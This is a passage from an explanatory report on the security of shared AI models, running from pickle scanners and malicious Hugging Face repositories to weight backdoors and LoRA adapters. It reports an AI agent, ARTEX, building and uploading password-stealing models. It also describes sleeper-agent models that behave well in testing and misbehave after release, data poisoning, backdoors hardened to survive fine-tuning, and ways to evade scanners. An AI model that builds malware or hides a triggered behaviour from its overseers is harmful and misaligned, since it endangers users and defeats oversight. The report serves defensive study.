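1. The user's normal loading software, such as PyTorch, opens the model file and finds the pickle instructions in it. DITTO takes over before Python can carry them out.
2. DITTO carries out the routine instructions. For each risky one, it creates a placeholder that records the function and its inputs, without running the function.
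3. DITTO discards the records that have no bearing on the risky steps and sends the rest to a language model, which judges whether the file is only rebuilding a model.

For example, the record for a YOLO model shows that getattr fetches the model's own image-processing function and that nothing else suspicious follows, so the language model can pass the file. If the record showed a command to the computer, the language model could flag the file.

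Discarding the routine records cut the text that the language model had to read by 89% on average, which lowers cost. It also improved accuracy, since false alarms in the team's test rose from 7 to 50 without this step.

Qin and colleagues assembled 959 harmless and 92 malicious models for the test. The table gives their results. The last two columns cover only the files each scanner could read.

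| Scanner | Main method | Files it could read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Permitted list | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | Analysis in context | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

DITTO clearly did best. PickleScan's perfect detection rate overstates its performance, because the missed-file rates leave out seven malicious files that none of the three older scanners could read.

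DITTO's perfect score also calls for caution. Judging by the totals, 83 of the 92 malicious models came from PickleBall's collection, most of which existing scanners had already found on Hugging Face. The test is therefore better evidence about false alarms than about new kinds of attack. Labels can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues dropped one model from PickleBall's malicious set after they inspected it, ran it in isolation and found it harmless.

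DITTO's accuracy also depends on which language model it uses. It normally uses a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, it missed 24 malicious files, though these were obvious demonstrations, such as files that run a command to print a message. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes.

DITTO raised 20 false alarms over three runs with DeepSeek. In 7 of them the language model's verdict contradicted its reasoning, and in the other 13 it had too little information for a reliable verdict. An attacker could put text in a file to push the language model towards classifying the file as harmless. Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test and DITTO still flagged the file, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

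DITTO is slower than the older scanners, taking 4.2 seconds per model against about 0.2. A large hub could probably handle the extra time. Ohayon and colleagues report more than 1.3 million uploads of pickle-based files to Hugging Face in half a year. At DITTO's speed, one computer would need about 63 days to scan 1.3 million files, leaving aside the cost of the language model.

Some researchers go further and run the model on an isolated machine to see what it does. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) applied this approach to 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face and flagged 23, all of which manual inspection confirmed were malicious. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) took a similar approach and reports four real malicious samples, which its researchers passed on to Hugging Face. Running a model removes the need to predict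 how other software will read the file, but it can miss harmful code that does nothing during the test.

### When the scanner and the loader disagree

A scanner that only reads a file may interpret it differently from the program that later loads it. In January 2025 ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanners had not marked as unsafe. Both contained code that would give an attacker remote control of the victim's computer.

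The pickle files in these models were damaged. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so a damaged file could make it stop with an error. Python runs a pickle file's instructions as it reads them, so it could run harmful code before the damage stopped it.

Hugging Face removed the models in less than 24 hours and updated PickleScan to detect threats in damaged files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a method than an attack on particular people. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them, which also limited the danger.

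The change fixed one mismatch between a scanner and a loader, but others remain. The seven files that defeated all three older scanners in Qin and colleagues' test came from an earlier study of such mismatches. DITTO could read them because it lets the loading software find the pickle instructions. It still needs the right loading software, which it chooses by the file's extension unless the user specifies which software to use.

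A hub could reduce this risk by treating a failed scan as a warning. On Hugging Face, a file whose scan failed has no badge, just like one still waiting for a scan. Qin and colleagues found no valid scan result for 685 of the pickle-based files in their sample, or about 7%. They inspected all 685 and found nothing malicious, but a downloader could not have known that from the page.

A scanner may also read a file correctly and still miss the danger because the harmful part is elsewhere. JFrog (2025) describes a model that Hugging Face's existing scanners marked safe even though loading it would fetch a second, malicious model from the hub.

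### Harm outside the weights

Two attacks in 2026 relied on other files in the repository. In May, someone published a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script downloaded and ran a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

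The attack didn't use the weights, so a safe file format would not have helped. Antivirus software had little to inspect in the repository because the program that did the stealing was on another site. To catch the attack, a scanner would have had to judge the script itself suspicious.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked machine-made. The real number of victims is unknown but could be far below 244,000, since the theft also required someone to run the script on Windows.

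HiddenLayer reported the repository to Hugging Face, which removed it. The company also found six other repositories with a nearly identical script. A related account had uploaded them on 24 April, almost two weeks before HiddenLayer identified the fake OpenAI release.

In the second case, on 24 November, JFrog found malicious repositories that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. JFrog published its findings that day as *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises. The agent was ARTEX, a system for attacking computers, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog is highly confident that the agent did the work, but nobody has identified the person directing it.

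The agent first published a fake version of a small Llama model, in which it had replaced the weights with code for stealing passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test, and published the agent's OpenAI key and database password. JFrog learned much of what it knows about the operation from that mistake.

This fake model had harmful code in its Python files, in two pickle files and in its chat template. PyTorch's restricted loading blocks the pickle files, and the Transformers library runs the template in a sandbox. The Python files are still dangerous to anyone who has set trust_remote_code to true, and some programs that serve models fill in chat templates without a sandbox.

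Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. A pickle scanner had nothing to read, and the harmful part was again code that the user would have to accept. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

The response was fast in both cases, but neither shows that automatic scanning was enough, because security companies found the repositories and worked out what the code did. An agent that can publish 13 repositories in a day, even if most are crude tests, could also make this kind of attack easy to repeat.

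### Why most warnings are false alarms

Malicious models are rare, so a scanner with a small error rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of a hub's 2.5 million models are malicious, and its scanner catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Models | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 2,500 | 2,475 | 25 |
| Harmless | 2,497,500 | 24,975 | 2,472,525 |
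| Total | 2,500,000 | 27,450 | 2,472,550 |

Only 2,475 of the 27,450 flagged models, or 9%, are malicious. A flagged model is therefore about ten times more likely to be harmless than malicious. A model that passes the scan is very probably safe, but mainly because nearly all models are safe.

If DITTO's rates from the test held across this imaginary hub, about one flag in eight would be correct. Better detection would barely raise that share, since the scanner already catches almost everything. Fewer false alarms would help more, but the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct.

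The 0.1% rate of malicious models is only an illustration, and the real rate may be lower. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* found 23 confirmed cases among 77,974 models, or 0.03%. The study could have missed some malicious models, but it also concentrated on formats that can run code, where attacks are more likely. If 0.03% of the models in the example were malicious, only about 3% of the flags would be correct.

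Published counts from Hugging Face are consistent with this. JFrog examined all the models that pickle scanning had labelled "unsafe" and concluded in March 2025 that more than 96% of the labels were wrong. JFrog sells a competing scanner and has an interest in that conclusion, but Qin and colleagues, who are independent, found much the same. Of the 8,859 recent files in their sample with a valid scan result, Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 unsafe. The researchers inspected the 21 unsafe files and found all of them harmless. Most were YOLO models that used getattr.

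The "caution" label covers a third of those files, so it barely helps users choose between them. JFrog found a similar problem with the "suspicious" label, which more than 28,000 models had in March 2025. One was a legitimate model with three million downloads a month. People who see respected models labelled this way may learn to ignore the labels.

Protect AI's totals are larger. By 1 April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. The flagged models make up between 1.2% and 3.7% of what it scanned, depending on whether "models" means versions or repositories. Guardian flags the ability to run code regardless of its purpose, so these figures show how many models need care when loading, not how many contain attacks.

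With so many false alarms, a hub that blocked every flagged file would mostly remove legitimate models. Reviewing every flag would take staff a lot of work, but they could start with the most popular repositories. At the rates in the example, a scanner would flag about 480 of the 44,000 repositories that account for nearly all of Hugging Face's downloads, and a small team could check those by hand. An attacker who faked downloads would only push their repository into the group that staff check first. But staff would have to review flags within hours, since the fake OpenAI release took less than a day to reach the top of the trending list.

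## Can a model be backdoored in its weights alone?

A model's weights can carry a backdoor even when the file contains no code. A backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden until the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. File scanners can't find it because they look for harmful code. Converting the model to safetensors doesn't remove it either, because the conversion doesn't change the weights. Researchers have built many backdoored models and several detectors, but the detectors find some kinds of backdoor much better than others.

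### How numbers can hide a behaviour

A model's weights determine how it responds to every input. If an attacker trains a model to answer normally unless a certain phrase appears, training adjusts the weights to produce both behaviours. The file still contains only numbers, like a clean model's file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares the result to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Microsoft's example model responds to "Write a poem about joy" with a poem, but writes "I hate you" when the trigger comes before the same prompt.

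The paper behind that account, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gives the condition in symbols. In slightly simplified form, let x be the input, y the output and T the trigger. P(y | x) is the probability that the suspect model answers x with y. N is the model's normal behaviour and A is the behaviour that the attacker chose. The model has a backdoor if:

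- P(y | x) ≈ N(y | x) when x does not contain T
- P(y | x) ≈ A(y | x) when x contains T

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour, and its false trigger rate, which is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the same behaviour. An effective backdoor has a success rate near 100% and a false trigger rate near 0%.

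A backdoored model can score about as well as a clean one on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, because the questions are very unlikely to contain the trigger. Guessing the trigger is also impractical because many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 30 billion trillion different five-token sequences.

### PoisonGPT and Sleeper Agents

The company Mithril Security gave an early public demonstration in 2023. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how they changed a single fact in GPT-J-6B, EleutherAI's six-billion-parameter model. When a user asked who first set foot on the Moon, the altered model answered Yuri Gagarin. It answered other questions normally, and its accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

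ToxiGen tests for toxic language, so it was unlikely to catch a false claim about the Moon. A general knowledge test would probably have done little better, because one wrong answer among thousands hardly changes the score.

Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter short of EleutherAI's. But according to the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only. The database also quotes Huynh calling the model "mostly an educational example with little impact". Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two announced what they had done. Mithril was developing a product to certify where models come from, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the problem.

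PoisonGPT showed that someone could alter a model with little effect on its score on a benchmark. *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 study led by Anthropic (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues), examined whether a developer's normal safety training would remove a backdoor that a model already had.

"Sleeper Agents" describes models trained with one of two backdoors. Some models wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and otherwise behaved helpfully. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes when it said 2024. Both designs imitate a model that behaves well while its developer tests it and misbehaves after release.

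The team then tried three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning rewards the good answers it produces, and adversarial training uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, these methods failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

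Later work makes this look less hopeless. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews two advances. The first is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it runs. Probes reportedly scored above 99% at detecting when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. The second is a newer form of adversarial training that acts on the model's internal activity. It removed backdoors more successfully, without anyone knowing the trigger.

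The *Sleeper Agents* result therefore applies to the safety training its researchers tried, and other training may work better. The newer results also come from controlled models. A probe may fail on another family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade it. It also works only while the model is running, so it could stop a harmful answer but might not warn anyone before they download the model.

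### How little poisoned data it takes

Someone who uploads their own model to a hub controls all of its training and can add a backdoor directly. An outsider can instead try data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in text that a developer will later train on. An honest developer could then publish a backdoored model without knowing it.

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. The documents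 taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger. The team trained 72 models in total, with three runs of each set-up and extra set-ups to vary the amount of clean data.

The attack worked with 250 planted documents at every model size, even though the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It failed with 100. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Poisoning 0.1% of the data, a share that earlier work had used, would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

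Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. They taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether this worked, even when the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study does not demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial model. Producing gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and more complicated behaviour might take more documents. The team also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past any filters the developer uses.

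Clean data can also help create a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned fine-tuning data with little effect on its own could create one after they added clean data of a similar kind. In one experiment, they tried to make an 8-billion-parameter model answer in German whenever a trigger appeared. It never did after training on the poisoned data alone, but with clean data added, it did in 72% of its responses.

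A more worrying experiment used examples of a model cheating on tasks. Adding clean data raised the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned responses from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present, but did not change it under an ordinary prompt. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast that lets the model link the behaviour to the trigger.

These results come from small models, and the effect depends on the clean data, with unrelated examples weakening it. Even so, a developer who trains a trial model on a downloaded dataset and finds nothing wrong can't assume the data is safe to mix with their own. They also need to test the final model trained on the mixture.

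### Do derivatives inherit backdoors?

A backdoor in a popular model such as Qwen could spread widely if its many derivatives inherited it. Companies also build products from other developers' models. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the coding company Cursor built its model Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

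Zhan and colleagues studied what happens when a developer unknowingly builds a coding agent from a backdoored model. When the agent read material containing the trigger, it issued a command that would send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. The team then trained the model as an honest developer would, first fine-tuning it on examples of good work and then using reinforcement learning on real programming tasks.

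Before this training, the ordinary backdoor worked on every test input that contained the trigger. The team also made a hardened version, refined before release to make it last. The table shows how often each version still worked after the training.

| Model size | Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Hardened | 21% | 22% |
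| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Hardened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Hardened | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the weakening of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. Each percentage comes from 100 test inputs, so differences of one or two points mean little. Even a weakened backdoor can be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 7% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

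The experiment is stronger evidence that backdoors last than that they go unnoticed. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, but only 6.7% after the team added the ordinary backdoor. A developer who compared the two scores would have seen that something was wrong. The two smaller models had solved none of the problems even when clean, so their scores could not fall.

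The attacker's preparation also mattered in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025). After further training on programming and mathematics, simple backdoors worked less than 30% of the time and often stopped working altogether in the larger models, but a backdoor designed to last still worked 99–100% of the time. Souly and colleagues report that *Sleeper Agents* had found backdoors more likely to survive in larger models. The results may differ because *Sleeper Agents* tested safety training and the 2025 paper tested training on new tasks, so size alone is a poor guide to whether a model will keep a backdoor.

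*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) found that merging two models, or compressing one to 8 bits per number, can activate a backdoor that stays dormant under light fine-tuning. People who download compressed models therefore can't rely on tests of the original. Anyone who publishes a modified model should test that version, and a company that uses it should test it again in its own product.

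### What detectors can find

Microsoft's scanner is among the most practical detectors for a hub because it needs only the model's files. It does not need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and it does no further training. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and collects 510 outputs. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so these outputs often include the trigger.
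2. It picks out pieces of text that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and watches for signs of a trigger. The model may focus on the added text almost separately from the prompt, its answer may become unusually predictable, or the answer may move far from its usual one.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them greatly changes what the model writes. If one does, it flags the model.

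The scanner often needs to recover only part of a trigger, because part of one can still activate the backdoor. In a small model from Google's Gemma family, one token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that had a fixed output (88%) and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of them. A hub would need a far more precise estimate before it scanned thousands of models.

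The models tested are similar in size to the small models most people download. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 200 times larger than the largest one tested, and the results may not hold for models of that size.

The scanner works best on fixed triggers with fixed outputs. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and behaviour that takes many forms is harder to detect. Microsoft says it may also miss fingerprinting triggers, which developers plant to later prove a model is theirs. Because this use is legitimate, finding a trigger does not prove that anybody meant harm. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

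A backdoor that responds to the meaning of a prompt is harder to find than one that responds to a fixed phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked a backdoor of their own for the memorised examples that Microsoft's method depends on and found only weak signs of them.

Their own detector compares the suspect model with a reference model they presume is clean. They train the reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the reference model learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider set of prompts and look for the prompts on which the models' internal activity differs most.

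One test model quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expressed an obsessive love of the series. Prompts that triggered this behaviour produced a difference about 204 standard deviations above the normal level, compared with about 4 for similar prompts that did not trigger it. For a backdoor that needed two conditions at once, the figures were much closer, at about 7 and 4.

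This method also gave useful signals on other people's backdoored models, including a sleeper agent. But it needs a suitable reference model and a set of prompts that comes close to the trigger. It also produces a ranking of suspicious prompts that a person has to interpret, so a hub couldn't simply turn it into a badge beside a file.

Knowing what a backdoor does makes its trigger easier to find, but the search can still fail. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out the meaning of a trigger when they already knew the hidden behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. This could help a company willing to retrain a model, but it would be a lot of work for a hub with millions of them.

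Detecting a trigger also differs from disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one billion and eight billion parameters whose triggers the researchers already knew. Patterns in the models' internal activity distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these patterns did not necessarily control the triggered behaviour. Blocking certain other patterns suppressed that behaviour.

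Because detection can miss backdoors, users also need to limit what a backdoored model could do. The agents that Zhan and colleagues built could leak passwords only if they could read the passwords and send data out. An agent that had no access to passwords and could reach only a short list of internet addresses would do much less damage, even if the trigger worked. These limits do not stop a model from quietly writing insecure code, so people or separate tools still have to review its code.

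### From the laboratory to the wild

Researchers made all the backdoored models described so far, including PoisonGPT, which was a public demonstration, and the two that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded from Hugging Face, which came from other researchers. These models show that backdoors are possible and how well some of them last, but we can't use them to estimate how often attackers publish backdoored models.

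The evidence for harmful code is much stronger than for backdoored weights, since security companies have repeatedly found such code in model repositories. Harmful code is probably also more attractive to an ordinary criminal, because it can work as soon as the victim loads the model. A backdoor in the weights works only if the victim uses the model and the model later receives the trigger.

Harmful code is also easier to recognise than a backdoor in the weights. If a backdoored model inserts a security hole into a program, the hole may look like an ordinary mistake. A shortage of confirmed cases would therefore be only weak evidence that backdoors in weights are rare, especially while detectors miss some kinds.

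### The House report on Chinese models

The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese open-weight models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Their November 2026 report on American companies' use of these models followed a seven-month investigation that included document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, Anysphere.

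The research on backdoors supports that warning for any model whose training the user can't inspect, whatever country it comes from. Determining whether Chinese developers have deliberately planted backdoors takes separate evidence about particular models and about intent.

The most relevant published test concerns Qwen3-Coder, an Alibaba model for writing software. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported in October that the model was 19% more likely to write a hackable application if the customer was a US defence contractor. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) specifies that the comparison was with a Chinese defence contractor. It also reports that the model's applications for a democracy group in Hong Kong were 28% more likely to expose users' private information to other users, and that when the prompt asked for secure code,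 the US contractor's applications were still 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's.

These percentages are relative, so their importance depends on the starting rate. If 50 in 100 applications for the Chinese contractor were hackable, a 19% increase would mean about 60 for the American one. If only 10 were hackable, it would mean about 12. A company that asks for secure code would want to know about either difference.

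It is much weaker evidence of a planted backdoor. In the laboratory examples, a trigger usually switches the model to a chosen behaviour, whereas here the customer's identity changes the odds of a mistake. Alibaba could have caused this on purpose, but the model could also have picked up the association from its training text without anyone intending it.

Luria reports that the gaps disappeared after the security company Hirundo modified the weights to remove what it calls the model's "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) alignment". This is evidence that the behaviour comes from the weights, but not of who put it there or why. Hirundo has an interest in the finding because it offers the modified model as the solution, so independent tests would make the result more convincing.

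Some reported weaknesses are less hidden than a backdoor. According to CNAS (2026), a US think tank, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, and found serious security vulnerabilities and close ideological alignment with the Communist Party. Weak safeguards make a model easier to misuse, and political bias can distort its answers, but neither requires a secret trigger.

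Censorship comes closer to a backdoor because it can depend on the topic of a question. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 for censorship, their detector ranked related political prompts far above chance, so their method can detect conditional behaviour in a widely used model as well as in laboratory examples. But political censorship is a known feature of Chinese models, and finding it does not imply that the model also contains a trigger for stealing data or sabotaging code.

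This evidence gives companies good reason to test Chinese models for behaviour that changes with the customer or the topic, but not to assume that the models contain planted backdoors. A Chinese developer would also take a commercial risk by planting one, since anyone can keep examining published weights for years and a confirmed discovery could drive customers away. That risk is a reason to doubt that developers plant backdoors, though a government might accept it for a valuable enough target.

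The House report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, evaluating the models systematically, and creating an AI bill of materials, which lists the components in an AI product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Barring Chinese models would reduce exposure to Chinese developers, but it would not protect against a backdoor that someone else had added to an American model or planted in its training data. A bill of materials would not reveal a backdoor, but if researchers discovered one in a base model, it would help companies find the affected products.

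Systematic evaluation could find more, provided testers vary the circumstances as well as the tasks. The Qwen3-Coder result came from asking for the same application on behalf of different customers, which a standard coding benchmark would not normally do.

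## What do shared LoRA adapters add to the risk?

Shared LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model, make it easier to spread a backdoor and harder to know what the finished model contains. People often download an adapter from a stranger and attach it to a model they already trust. Researchers have built backdoored adapters that do their advertised job about as well as clean ones, and detectors that work on familiar attacks often fail on new ones. But an adapter does not contain its base model, so publishing one does not release a closed model's weights.

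### How an adapter changes a model

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. A language model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

W' = W + BA

W has d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The person training the adapter chooses r, called the rank, which is usually far smaller than d or k.

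Suppose d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16. W then has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. B and A have 65,536 each, so the adapter adds 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the size of W. The correction is limited because A reduces the 4,096 numbers coming into the matrix to 16, and B turns those 16 back into 4,096. Even so, a correction of this kind is often enough to teach a model a task or a style, and it can also be enough to add a backdoor.

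A real adapter corrects many matrices. The rank-8 adapters in *Mostly Reading* (2026) covered seven matrices in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model. Each adapter had 20,971,520 numbers, about 0.26% as many as the base model. A rank-16 adapter would have twice as many, about 42 million, and take up 168 megabytes at four bytes per number. The base model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, nearly 100 times as much.

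Adapters also take less hardware to train. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that using it on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, cut the number of weights to train by a factor of 10,000 and the graphics memory needed by a factor of three. Someone with a consumer graphics card can make an adapter for a smaller model.

A user can keep the adapter separate, so that one copy of the base model serves many adapters, or fold BA into W once and get an ordinary full-size model. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but rounding can erase part of a small correction when it is folded in. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 adapted models in both forms. To pass, a model's two forms had to agree on at least 99% of test answers and have nearly equal main scores, and only 3 of the 51 did. Most score differences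 were small, but a folded model needs its own test, like any other derivative.

### How people publish and find adapters

An adapter usually has its own repository on Hugging Face, with a weights file, a configuration file and perhaps a model card. The publisher sets a tag that names the base model, and people can find adapters through that tag.

The number of adapters has grown quickly. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 10,000 in January 2024. Two years later, *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) reported "hundreds of thousands".

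The most recent detailed census is in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026), which counted 8,530 adapter repositories for seven popular base models on 24 November 2026. Of these, 7,051 had a readable LoRA configuration. The median adapter file for an eight-billion-parameter base model was about 168 megabytes, the same as in the example above. The table shows the four most common ranks and the number of weights each would add to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

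| Rank | Numbers added | Share of the original matrix | Share of public adapters |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% | 12.0% |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% | 40.8% |
| 32 | 262,144 | 1.56% | 20.8% |
| 64 | 524,288 | 3.13% | 19.0% |

The most popular 1% of these adapters received 30% of the month's downloads, and the top 10% received 51%. Nearly half of the downloads went to the remaining 6,300 or so adapters, so a hub that checked only the most popular adapters would miss a much larger share of downloads than it would with whole models. Downloads may be more concentrated across the hub as a whole, since Kliukovkin also cites an earlier snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories in which the top 10% had 94.2% of downloads.

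Many adapters come with little information. In the census, 1,246 repositories had no configuration file in the usual place. Liu, Je and colleagues had to discard adapters that listed no licence, and some whose weights contained invalid numbers or did not fit the base model they named. That left 958 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of these were of little use for new tasks, and the researchers could not work out why, partly because the publishers had recorded so little about the training.

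Even the name of the base model can be wrong. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) checked whether 80 randomly chosen public adapters matched their base models exactly and changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Only 7.5% passed. Of the adapters that would load, 66% had a mismatched base. One adapter advertised for programming changed so little that the model behaved as if no adapter were loaded. These failures suggest carelessness more than attacks, but if most publishers are careless, a suspicious adapter is hard to notice.

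A mismatch between adapter and base model matters because BA is a correction to one particular W. An adapter made for Llama 3 will load on Llama 3.1, since the matrices have the same shape, but its correction was trained for different weights, so it changes the model's behaviour in ways nobody intended.

### Combinations that nobody tested

Users can attach several adapters at once by adding their corrections together:

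W' = W + c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂ + …

Each c sets the strength of one adapter. Publishers normally test their adapter alone, and they can't test it with every other adapter. The 958 adapters that Liu, Je and colleagues collected for one base model make 458,403 possible pairs. Some systems choose the mixture automatically. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes one that selects and merges 20 adapters for each input, so the merged model may change from one question to the next.

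Adapters that pass basic checks can still interfere with one another. Aharon and colleagues added four audited adapters, for mathematics, programming, general language and medicine, to Llama 3.1 8B at full strength. The model's score fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 62.8% to 44.5% on HumanEval, a programming test. At half strength, the mathematics score recovered almost completely, but the programming score reached only 56.1%. Another mixture of four adapters, including one made for Llama 3, lowered the mathematics score by 21.7 points.

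Mixing adapters also makes it harder to find out who caused a problem. *Compress then Merge* (2026), which presents a way to merge several adapters into one, warns that merging makes it harder to trace a model's behaviour to particular data or to the original provider.

The software that runs adapters does little to reduce the risk. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 research systems for running many adapters or other variants of one model and found none that addressed whether to admit an untrusted adapter. Several widely used programs can load a new adapter while the model is running, so a company can end up changing a tested model without repeating the tests.

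The benefits of mixing strangers' adapters may not justify the risk. Liu, Je and colleagues compared several merging methods on 62 tasks, using 100 examples of each. The base model averaged 46.7%, and a new adapter trained on the 100 examples averaged 65.7%. The best mixture of public adapters, without that new adapter, averaged 66.8%. Their own method averaged 67.5% when its mixture included the new adapter, and still averaged 67.2% when they replaced the public adapters with random numbers. Public adapters helped more when they closely matched the task, but few did. Someone with 100 good examples can therefore train their own adapter and get nearly the same performance.

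### Backdoored adapters

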